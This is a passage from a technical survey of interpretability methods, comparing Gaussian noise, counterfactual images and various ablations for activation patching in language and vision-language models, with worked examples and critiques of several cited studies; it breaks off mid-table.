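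Zhang and Nanda looked for breakdowns of this sort in language models by comparing, on five tasks, two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key tokens. The other, token replacement, swaps these tokens for similar ones, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", which gives an ordinary prompt with a different answer.

| Task | Model | How the results differed |
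|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact about a named subject | GPT-2 XL | Noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers 2 to 5 times as high |
| Completing a sentence with one of two names | GPT-2 small | The two methods detected different attention heads |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | Measured by probability, noise marked seven heads as helpful and replacement marked three, with two in common |
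| Completing Python documentation | A four-layer attention-only model | Noise marked more heads when measured by logit difference, but both methods consistently found the same two main heads |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction, and the methods nearly agreed for multiplication |

Noise gave a much stronger peak for factual recall but a weaker one for addition, so it does not always exaggerate localisation. A simple correction, such as dividing every noise effect by a constant, therefore would not work.

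The effect of noise inside the network is easiest to see in the task with two names, because earlier research had identified the attention heads that solve it. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name-mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

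With probability as the metric, token replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Noise injection detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Neither method detected any heads outside the known circuit, but both missed important heads inside it, and noise injection gave an effect with the wrong sign for one of those.

That head was 0.10 (head 10 of layer 0, counting from zero). On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model. Restoring the head appeared to hurt performance under noise, but never under token replacement. The effect was clearest when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or the divergence between output distributions. They plotted the head's attention and found that its usual pattern had largely disappeared under noise. They suggest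 that the head is affected most because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

Zhang and Nanda also examined the name-mover heads. On 500 clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved the pattern with the names exchanged. Noise left weights of 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda interpret this as a disrupted mechanism, but a working mechanism might also split attention nearly evenly if it no longer had information about which name had occurred twice.

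The restoration experiment is harder to explain by missing information. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do, the normalised logit difference (where 1 means full recovery) was 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. The name movers' attention pattern also returned almost to normal under replacement but not under noise. The missing information was available again in both cases, so something else must have interfered under noise. They speculate that further corrupted signals reached the name movers by other routes.

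Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They tested text-only models with at most 6 billion parameters. The comparison is also confounded because noise removes the identity of the second name, whereas replacement supplies a conflicting one. The two methods might therefore give somewhat different results even if noise left every mechanism intact.

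### Interactions that grow with the size of the change

A further reason for such differences is that noise usually changes activations by a larger amount. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse why corrupting and restoring the same component can give different effects, even when both inputs are natural. The banana example shows the quantity they study. Its logit differences were 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and 2 when the experimenter restored one component. Suppose that corrupting only that component in the clean run gives 3. Then

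restoration effect = 2 − (−1) = 3

corruption effect = 4 − 3 = 1

interaction = corruption effect − restoration effect = −2.

The component accounts for 60% of the total effect in one test and 20% in the other. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the network receives clean input, for example because other components carry the same information.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction:

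|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C.

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the clean and the corrupted input, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and C is the maximum curvature of the output metric over the region between the runs. If the metric is linear in that region, C is zero and both tests give the same effect, however large the changes are.

They checked how closely the two tests agree by ranking the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. In the two-name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt used the same names with their roles swapped, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. For six heads, they also moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value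 to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

Restoring one name-mover head in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. A researcher who used only the corruption test would have ranked it twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers also fell, from ranks between 4 and 12 in the restoration test to between 15 and 128 in the corruption test.

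These experiments used natural prompts, but the formula suggests that large noise could make such disagreements worse. Additive noise at three standard deviations moves an activation by about three times its own length. A counterfactual activation with the same length as the original and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it is only 0.45 lengths away. If the component and its bypass both changed in these proportions, and the curvature were equal, the upper limit on the interaction would be about 45 times as high for noise. The actual interaction could still be small, because the formula gives only an upper limit. Natural prompts also produce gaps between the corruption and restoration effects, so such a gap does not prove that the activations are unnatural.

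### Hidden pathways that give the expected answer

A false positive is especially hard to notice when the intervention produces exactly the answer that the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues built a circuit with four inputs and three hidden units to show how this can happen. Each unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

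u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃.

The circuit assigns an input to class A if the score s is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, a standard way to construct an intervention. The averages are [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for class A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for class B, so the added vector is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

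| Activation | [x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄] | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B changed to A, case 1 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B changed to A, case 2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
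| Either changed activation after projection | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases and yields the two scores that natural class-A activations have, so nothing in the output looks suspicious. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. The researcher has therefore made the circuit output "A" through a different mechanism from the one it uses to recognise A on real inputs.

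As a check, Grant and colleagues then propose projecting the changed activation onto the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of the natural class-A activations. There are only two such activations here, so the hull is the line segment [t, 1 − t, 1, 0] for t between 0 and 1. After the projection, the circuit no longer outputs "A", and they take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the changed activation leaving the natural distribution.

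This check cannot identify a hidden pathway by itself. Both changed activations project to the same point, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which scores 0, so the effect also disappears in case 2, even though no silent unit fired there. The score in case 2 came from u₁, which had the same value as it does for a natural class-A input.

The score along the segment is 0.5 − t for t below 0.5 and 0.5t − 0.25 for t above 0.5, so it is 0 only at the midpoint, which is where the projection moves both activations. The midpoint is also the average of the two natural class-A activations, so the circuit does not classify the average class-A activation as class A. When an effect disappears under projection, the projection may have closed a hidden pathway, or it may have moved the activation to a point where the normal mechanism gives no response.

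Recording which units fire would settle case 1 but not case 2. In case 2, u₁ fires only because x₄ keeps half of its class-B value, which adds 0.25 to the input of u₁. On natural inputs, x₄ never contributes to the score, because it is zero in three of the activations and only raises the input of u₁ to exactly 0 in the fourth. The connection from x₄ to u₁ therefore affects the output only under the intervention. Whether it counts as a hidden pathway depends on whether one looks for silent units or silent connections.

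A second example from Grant and colleagues contains no silent unit at all. A layer computes

y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

and the decision depends on the sign of y. On every real input, x₁ equals x₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends only on x₃ and x₄. Take [1, 1, 1, 1], which gives y = 1, and [3, 3, −1, −1], which gives y = −1. Copying only x₂ from the second activation into the first produces [1, 3, 1, 1] and y = −1. The decision flips, and y takes exactly the value it had for the second input. A researcher would naturally conclude that x₂ carries the information behind the decision, which is false. Copying x₁ and x₂ together gives [3, 3, 1, 1] and y = 1, with no effect.

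Grant and colleagues consider such an exact balance unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if real inputs used only a few available dimensions. A related false positive can occur when researchers search for a single direction that encodes a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a patched direction may combine two others. One differs between inputs but has no influence on the output, and the other can influence the output but normally stays constant. Because the inputs differ along the first direction, patching also changes the activation along the second, so the answer changes through a route that the model did not use.

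### When an unnatural activation does no harm

A result can still be valid when an intervention moves activations outside the natural distribution. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two coordinates. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may produce a combination that no real input would, but the output stays the same. In general, adding v to the activation h does not change the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. The vectors v that satisfy this condition make up the null space of W.

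The change in this example is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but not to a claim about the first coordinate's contribution, which has changed by 5. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all the remaining computation. A change belongs to the behavioural null-space if it leaves the final output the same for every activation in a chosen set. A claim about the final output is then safe for those activations, but the layers in between may have behaved unusually before the difference cancelled out.

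They also describe a case in which only the sign of a value matters. Suppose a VLM represents ripeness along one direction, later layers use only whether the value is positive or negative, and brighter photographs give larger values. If an experimenter copies the small positive value from a dark photograph of a ripe banana into the run for a bright one, the answer remains "ripe", but the activation now has a combination of brightness and ripeness value that never occurs naturally. This combination would be a problem for a claim about how brightness and ripeness vary together inside the model, but not for the claim that the direction determines the answer about ripeness.

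For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that no one can list all the harmless changes without specifying the claim. Researchers may even want to create an unnatural change in the null-space to check that the model ignores it. Noise injection has a similar legitimate use. An engineer who wants to know whether a VLM tolerates a faulty camera sensor can add realistic sensor noise and measure the accuracy, because the question is about unusual inputs. But a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence about which visual information the model uses on good photographs.

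### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A change that seems harmless may have been tested only where it has no effect. Grant and colleagues call the hidden consequences dormant behavioural changes, and they extend the four-input circuit to illustrate them. The extended circuit chooses among three classes by comparing

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + v − 1,

where v is a value supplied by the context. The highest score wins, and A wins ties against B.

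In case 1, the natural class-A activation gives scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 1 for C, so the circuit outputs "A" until v exceeds 1.25. The class-B activation that the intervention changed to A has u₃ = 0.5, so its scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, and the circuit switches to "C" when v exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only v = 0 would find that the intervention reproduces class A perfectly, but for any v between 0.75 and 1.25 the intervention produces "C" where the natural activation would produce "A". Grant and colleagues describe this range as 0.75 to 1, which is only part of the range that follows from the equations.

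In an experiment on a language model, the effect of random noise depended on context in a comparable way. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can detect that researchers have injected a concept vector into its activations. As a control, the researchers replaced the concept vector with Gaussian noise of the same length and measured the change in the probability of the answer "yes" across 9 concepts, 10 random seeds and 16 ways of framing the prompt. On average, noise raised the probability by 0.24 percentage points, against 21.1 points for real concept vectors.

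In one of the 16 framings, which combined a vague wording with a poetic document, noise raised it by 10.9 points. The other 15 must therefore have averaged about −0.5 points. The real concept vectors still had a much larger effect in the poetic framing, at 45.1 points, so the main finding of *Latent Introspection* still holds. But a researcher who saw only the average would have believed that this noise never matters, even though testing only the poetic framing would have suggested that it matters a good deal.

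Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context. For a VLM, the context includes the wording of the question, the other objects in the picture and the text that precedes the image. Noise on the background tokens may leave the answer to "What colour is the banana?" unchanged but change the answer to "How many bananas are there?", and only a test with the second question would reveal this.

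### Noise that the model reads as content

A VLM's encoder produces visual tokens from a noise image just as it does from a photograph, and the language model may associate those tokens with concepts it has learned, such as fabric, gravel or television static. A noise image is therefore not necessarily equivalent to the absence of an image, although researchers often use it that way.

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report an experiment in which noise and blank images had different effects. They studied six VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. To obtain a vector for a concept such as "fish", they ran a model on 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference between the activations at the last token. They then added this vector to one layer while the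 model described an unrelated picture. When they added the "fish" vector while a model described a photograph of fruit, for example, the description mentioned what appeared to be a fish in a glass.

Deng and colleagues recorded two outcomes. The success rate is the share of descriptions in which a separate language model judged the injected concept to be present. The logit boost is the factor by which the injection multiplies the exponentiated logit of the concept's word. They compared these outcomes on natural scenes without the concept, plain white images and images of Gaussian pixel noise.

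Injection was most effective on natural scenes. White images gave the largest logit boost, but the models seldom mentioned the concept. Noise images gave a smaller boost but a higher success rate. Deng and colleagues attribute this to "visual pareidolia", by analogy with people who see faces in clouds. On their account, the random texture contains spurious details that the model can interpret as the injected object, whereas a white surface has none.

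The comparison shows that noise and blank images are not interchangeable. The explanation is less certain, because Deng and colleagues inferred it from the two outcomes and did not test it separately. A white image may be easy for a model to describe as blank, while a noise image may be hard to describe as anything. The injected vector would then change the output more easily on noise, even if the model detected no fish-like shapes in it. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the model attends to particular patches of noise when it mentions the fish, and whether replacing those patches with other noise removes the mention.

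The two outcomes also disagree partly because an injection that raises the logits of all words equally increases the logit boost but leaves every probability unchanged. The largest peak that Deng and colleagues report for objects is a factor of 5.2 × 10²¹, or a rise of about 50 in the logit. When they injected vectors at five times the normal strength, the boost became even larger, but the success rate collapsed for injections in the last layers. A strong internal response to an unnatural activation is therefore a poor predictor of the model's output.

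In the banana experiment, noise that the model interprets as content would change the baseline for every other measurement. Suppose that a corrupted run without any visual evidence would give a logit difference of −1. If the model interprets the noise as dry grass and shifts towards "yellow", the result might be −2, which would raise the total effect from 5 to 6. If it interprets the noise as a lawn and shifts towards "green", the result might be 0, which would lower the total effect to 4. Averaging over noise samples does not remove this error if the model misinterprets them all in the same way. Prompting the model to describe the noise images before the experiment is an easy way to check for such misinterpretations, although the descriptions may not reveal every association that affects the answer.

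## Using counterfactual images and natural activations in place of noise

An experimenter can avoid disrupting the network by replacing noise with an ordinary image or with activations that the model computed on real inputs, though the two methods are suited to different questions.

| What the experimenter inserts | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Which component restores any usable information? |
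| A counterfactual image | Which component carries the difference between the two images? |
| The same image with a different prompt | Which component carries the effect of the instruction? |
| A component's average over many inputs (mean ablation) | Does the answer depend on what is specific to this input? |
| A component's activation on another real input (resampling) | What happens when the component supplies real but wrong information? |
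| The fixed value that harms performance least (optimal ablation) | How well can the model do if the component cannot respond to the input? |

With a counterfactual image or a changed prompt, the clean and corrupted runs are both ordinary, and only the patched run mixes activations that may not normally occur together. The three ablations alter activations directly, so the ablated run itself can contain such a mixture.

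### How to build a counterfactual image

For the green banana, the experimenter needs a second picture that shows the same banana in yellow. It can come from a dataset of similar pairs, an image editor or, for the most control, code that draws simple scenes. Both pictures should have the same dimensions, because many VLMs produce more tokens for larger images and patching copies activations position by position. If the banana is slightly further left in the second picture, a token that covers its middle in the first may cover its edge in the second, and the patch will transfer shape as well as colour.

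The model must answer "green" for one picture and "yellow" for the other, since otherwise there is no difference to trace. The three runs then proceed as before, with the picture of the yellow banana in place of the noise.

Such an experiment traces only the difference between the pictures, so restoring a component that recognises the banana has almost no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. If the experiment used noise instead, restoring the same component might have a large effect.

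Editing can also leave traces, such as a blurred outline, that affect the answer. One check is to repaint the banana in its original green with the same tool, which should leave the answer unchanged.

A well-chosen counterfactual can reveal what kind of information a component carries. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. In their example, the clean question was about the left square, which was red. The counterfactual image had different colours, and the question was about the right square, which was black. They copied the activation at the last position from the counterfactual run into the clean run. The model should then answer "blue", the colour of the right square in the clean image,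 if the activation carries a square's position, or "black" if it carries a colour.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the activation had no effect in layers 0 to 19. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name the square at the copied position, and from layer 23 on, it made the model give the copied colour. The model therefore seems to select a position first and then retrieve the colour. Injecting noise could have shown that both groups of layers matter, but not that they carry different information.

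### NOTICE and its case against Gaussian noise

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) proposed corrupting an image by swapping it for a similar one that differs in one labelled property. They call the two images a semantic image pair and the method NOTICE. They took the pairs from three existing datasets and turned the labels into two-option questions, such as whether a person feels happy or angry.

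| Dataset | Example of a pair | Accuracy of BLIP | Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | A puppy or a goat lying on grass | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | A modern or an ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | A happy or an angry face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

The accuracies are low partly because an answer had to match the label exactly, including capitalisation. The patching experiments used 500 questions per task that BLIP had answered correctly, with the correct option first in half of them. For SVO-Probes, the results therefore apply only to the minority of questions that BLIP answered correctly.

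Golovanevsky and colleagues also corrupted the text, by replacing both options in the question with those from another example. They then restored one attention head at a time. In BLIP, they did this at the word for the correct answer. Restoring heads at that word in LLaVA had almost no effect (at most 0.016 logits on average), so they restored them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where some heads had an effect of 0.4.

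They call a head universal if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in every task. BLIP had three such cross-attention heads:

- Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) attends from the answer word to the matching part of the image. For words that name an emotion, this is the area around the mouth. It mattered under both image and text corruption.
- Head 5.3 mostly attends away from the named object. It mattered only under image corruption.
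- Head 0.11 draws attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive much of it. It mattered only under text corruption.

LLaVA had six or seven heads (the paper gives both numbers) that mattered under both corruptions, and all of them behaved like head 0.11. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads link words to image regions and self-attention heads do not. They tested only one model of each type, so the difference could also come from the models' size or training. They infer the heads' roles from attention maps, which show where a head attends but not what it does with the content.

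In BLIP, they also found effects of up to 20% under image corruption and 6% under text corruption, and they suggest that the model relies more on the image. The two corruptions are hard to compare because the changed image supports a different answer, while the changed question no longer includes the correct answer.

They base their case against Gaussian noise partly on Zhang and Nanda's results for language models, but they also compare noise directly with semantic image pairs. When they restored MLP outputs, the semantic pairs gave strong effects in the early and middle layers, while noise gave them only in the last layers. Pairs they made by repainting part of a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion gave maps similar to those from SVO-Probes. In BLIP, later cross-attention layers receive the corrupted image again under both kinds of corruption, so this alone cannot explain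 why only noise confined the effects to the last layers.

The comparison shows that the type of corruption changes the result, but it does not show which result is correct. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the image pairs because the maps resemble those from text corruption, and because earlier work on language models found the middle layers important. Neither reason establishes where a VLM processes images. They also compare the maps only by eye and report no head-level results for noise, so it is unclear whether noise would have missed the three universal heads in BLIP.

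The two images in a pair can differ in more than their labels. A photograph of a puppy on grass and one of a goat on grass can differ in lighting, viewpoint and background, and two faces usually belong to different people. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders recognise objects regardless of such variation. Even if they do, the activations still differ, and the patch transfers these differences along with the intended one.

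### V-SEAM: editing one region of a photograph

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) edits a photograph instead of looking for a second one. GPT-4o changes one element of the question, for example replacing "red" with "green". A segmentation tool outlines the relevant object, and an image editor repaints that region. Wang, Hu and Jiang inspected the results and discarded about 10% of the edits because they had failed or had altered something outside the region. Without such inspection, a study's edited images are likely to include these errors.

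They applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, using 12,647 yes/no questions about objects, attributes such as colour and material, and relations such as actions and spatial arrangements. Patching suggested that both models link objects to the words of the question in roughly layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the last position, attention had its greatest effect in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP, while the MLPs had theirs later, in layers 18 and 23 respectively. The earlier effect for objects may partly reflect the size of the edits, since replacing an animal changes more of the image than recolouring it.

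Wang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and changed its answer on the edited one. This ensures that there is a total effect to trace. It also removes every case in which the model ignored the edit, so the results can't show how often the models use the property.

Their findings about attention heads come from a different test that does not use the edited images. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in the same layer and measured the probability of the correct answer. This resembles mean ablation but averages over heads instead of inputs. Each head's output passes through its own part of the layer's output matrix, so the same coordinate can represent different things in different heads. The average of the other heads may therefore be unlike anything the replaced head produces.

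Even so, the selected heads do affect accuracy. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, and removing the ten most harmful raised it to 88.5%, while removing ten random heads barely changed it (84.6%). Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised accuracy to 89.5%. These gains are probably overstated because the same questions were used to choose the heads. On POPE, the same adjustment improved accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

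### Patching between ordinary and oddly coloured objects

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used pairs of images that differ only in the colour of a familiar object, such as a blue and a yellow banana. The researchers ran each model on the blue banana and overwrote activations at one layer with those from the yellow banana. They chose the layer near the point where the score for "blue" normally overtakes the score for "yellow". A flip means the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. They tested nine models with 100 pairs each.

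| Positions overwritten | Answers that flipped, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The result for all positions is weak evidence about the chosen layer. Overwriting every position gives the later layers the same input as in the run on the yellow banana, so the model should give the same answer as in that run. This would happen at any layer, provided that no image features enter later. The flip rate therefore mainly reflects how often the model names the colour shown in each of the two pictures. *Arbitration Failure* also treats the absence of flips towards the unusual colour as evidence that the effect has only one direction. That absence also follows from the design, since the inserted activations come from a picture with the usual colour.

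The result for image tokens is more informative, because the text positions keep what they computed from the blue banana. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the flip rate was 82% for all positions but 57% for image tokens alone, which suggests that the text positions already held some of the colour information. In the three largest models, the two rates were the same.

The failure of patching at the last position depends on the layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the score for the visible colour overtook the score for the usual colour at layer 19.8 on average. Cui and colleagues, using a different task, found that the last position of the same model did not carry a transferable colour until layer 23. Patching the last position at the crossover layer may therefore have been too early, so its failure there doesn't show that it can't work in VLMs.

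### Keeping the image fixed and changing the prompt

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* successfully patched the last position using runs with the same image but different questions. The researchers showed the model a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. In models that process the image before the question and let no information flow from later tokens to earlier ones, the visual tokens have identical activations in both runs, so any difference must come from how the model handles the question. This contrast can find components that determine whether the answer follows the image or prior knowledge, but not components that detect the colour.

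The study covered five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. It scored each attention head by how far copying its output moved the answer in either direction, and selected the 2.5 to 4.8% of heads whose combined score was more than two standard deviations from the mean. This small percentage is weak evidence that few heads are involved, because the same threshold would select about 4.6% of values from a normal distribution.

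The main evidence is that zeroing the outputs of the heads that promoted the copied answer flipped 68 to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of those based on the picture. The researchers conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and need these heads to override it.

Part of this asymmetry may have another cause. When the question asked for the usual colour, the models gave it for only 18 to 56% of the oddly coloured pictures, and the analysis used only examples in which they answered both questions correctly. Answers from prior knowledge may therefore have been close to flipping already. Removing heads that opposed the copied answer also flipped up to 19% of the answers from prior knowledge, but at most 0.9% of those based on the picture.

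As a check, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed the strawberry's colour. Removing the heads they found this way flipped 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers based on the picture. In the two PaliGemma models, it flipped more of the answers based on prior knowledge than those based on the picture, so heads that respond to a change of colour are not necessarily specific to reporting it. The researchers propose pairing each prompt with each image in future work, to separate the effect of the conflict from the effects of the prompt and the image.

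### Mean ablation, resampling and optimal ablation

If no suitable second image exists, the experimenter can replace a component's activation directly. In mean ablation, the experimenter runs the model on many images and replaces the activation at the chosen layer and position with its average over those images. The choice of images determines what information this removes. An average over photographs of bananas keeps what bananas have in common and removes the colour of the particular banana in the original image, though it will lean towards "yellow" if most of the bananas are yellow. An average over photographs of all kinds also removes most of the information that the object is a banana.

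The average activation may not match any real one. If activations have the value +1 along some direction for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit, the average over an equal number of each is 0, a value that any single picture of fruit might not produce. Averaging also shortens vectors. Suppose the part common to all images makes up 20% of an activation's squared length, and the parts specific to each image cancel in the average. The average then has √0.2, or about 0.45, times the usual length. If it replaces the whole activation, layer normalisation scales it back up, and the common part enters the next computation at 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times its usual strength.

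Resampling avoids this by inserting the activation from one randomly chosen real input. Taken by itself, that activation is natural, but it brings its own content. Suppose that half of the reference images show green bananas and half yellow ones. Inserting a "green" activation leaves the logit difference at 4, and inserting a "yellow" one lowers it to −2. The average over many draws is 1. Mean ablation would also give 1 if the logit difference depended linearly on the component, because

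average of M(a) = M(average of a)

for any linear metric M. If the two methods give clearly different results with the same reference images, the dependence is therefore nonlinear. Even when the averages agree, a single resampled run can't distinguish between losing the right information and receiving the wrong information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, argue that common ablations can overstate a component's importance because the replacement itself misleads the rest of the model. They search for the constant that does the least damage:

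a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(a)].

Here L(a) is the model's loss on an input when the component outputs a regardless of that input, and E is the average over inputs. By definition, a* gives the lowest average loss of any fixed value, so its average loss is no higher than that of zero, the mean, or activations drawn independently of the input.

The search optimizes only the loss, so the constant need not resemble a natural activation, and it may keep the loss low through a hidden pathway. An unbalanced dataset can also distort the result. If "yes" is the correct answer to every question, a constant that pushes the model towards "yes" will make a component that detects objects look unnecessary. Experimenters should balance the answers and measure the loss on examples not used to choose the constant.

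### How patches from natural runs can mislead

Activations from real images can also lead to a wrong conclusion if the experimenter patches too few of them. Cui and colleagues tested where VLMs represent the positions of the three squares. They swapped the tokens of the left and right squares, using a counterfactual image designed to keep the colours in place and change only the position information. If a square's own tokens determine where the model places it, the model should now name the square on the opposite side.

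Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. When the researchers also swapped the strips of background in line with the squares, Qwen2-VL-7B switched its answer to the opposite square, whether they patched the visual tokens at the input or the activations at any layer up to 24. The other four models showed the same contrast, although the layers differed. In Pixtral-12B, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it failed at the input but worked from layer 1 onwards. The researchers attribute this to the extra image features that DeepStack adds to the early layers.

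A probe could read the position from the squares' own tokens with nearly perfect accuracy, and the background strips held the same information. After the smaller swap, the squares' tokens indicated one side and the surrounding background the other. The negative result may therefore mean that the background outweighed the squares, not that the squares' tokens carried no usable information. An experimenter who had patched only the objects might have wrongly concluded that the visual tokens do not determine position. The larger swap included the squares, so it shows that the squares and background together are sufficient, but not that the background is sufficient alone.

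To test what the language model does without this information, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy on the squares fell from 98–100% to 57–62% in three models (chance is 33%). Swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers now flipped the answer, which suggests that the language model builds its own representation of position as a backup.

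Every token in this test came from a real image, but the combination was unusual. The replacement probably changed more than the information about position, because some results are hard to explain by the loss of that information alone. With pictures of everyday objects in place of squares, Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 96% to 19%, well below chance. Pixtral-12B improved from 55% to 78% on coloured shapes.

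On photographs from COCO, Cui and colleagues instead strengthened the position signal by adding the probe's directions to all visual tokens. This intervention, with its strength chosen on separate examples, corrected 22 to 38% of two models' errors, while random directions corrected 0 to 19%. The test sets contained only 21 to 41 errors each, but the result suggests that the signal matters in photographs as well as in drawings of squares.

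As the disc example from Grant and colleagues showed, natural parts can form an unnatural whole. Their proof gives the exact condition. If the disc has centre c and radius r, a patch that takes its first coordinate from c + u and its second from c + v lies at

c + (u₁, v₂),

which is outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² exceeds r².

How often this happens depends on the shape of the natural distribution. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of randomly chosen pairs produce a point outside it, but almost every pair does if the activations lie only on the rim.

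The same reasoning extends to patches of whole tokens if we treat the activations at all positions of a layer as one long vector. Overwriting an object's tokens replaces one block of coordinates and keeps the rest, as in the experiment with the squares. Patching more of the tokens that normally vary together makes the combination of patched and original activations more natural, but it also replaces more of the later layers' input. Once the patch replaces all of that input, as in the full swap between the blue and the yellow banana, the answer has to change whichever layer the experimenter chose.

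## Repeating an experiment with several corruptions

Noise, blank images, counterfactual images and average activations have different weaknesses, so an experimenter can repeat an experiment with several of them and check whether the result holds. Agreement is good evidence only if the corruptions are unlikely to fail in the same way.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attention head carries the banana's colour. Each corruption marks 90% of the heads that carry it, but also 30% of those that do not. If noise marks the head, the probability that it carries the colour rises to

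0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

If a second corruption with independent errors also marks it, the probability becomes 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 90%. But if the second corruption always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 75%.

Gaussian noise, uniform noise and zeros probably share many errors, because each can disturb attention in later layers or activate a backup route. Blur and pixel noise both mainly destroy fine detail and may leave the colour of a large banana readable. A counterfactual image has other weaknesses, such as traces of editing. So if experiments with noise and with a counterfactual image identify the same head, a single artifact is less likely to explain both results.

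Varying another part of the analysis is not a substitute for varying the corruption. Liu and colleagues, who used only three-sigma noise, varied the minimum effect size for including a component in a pathway from 0.25 to 0.35. Both pathways appeared in all five models at every setting, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold, but every threshold was applied to the same noisy runs.

To test the effect of the corruption, one could repeat the selection with counterfactual images and count the components selected both times. Some overlap would occur by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Liu and colleagues selected 26 of 72 components, and two random selections of that size would share about 9 on average (26²/72).

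### Making the comparison fair

Two corruptions can seem to disagree only because one is stronger. Suppose the clean logit difference for the banana is 4, and restoring a head adds exactly 1 under either corruption:

| Corruption | Corrupted run | Patched run | Total effect | Raw recovery | Fraction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
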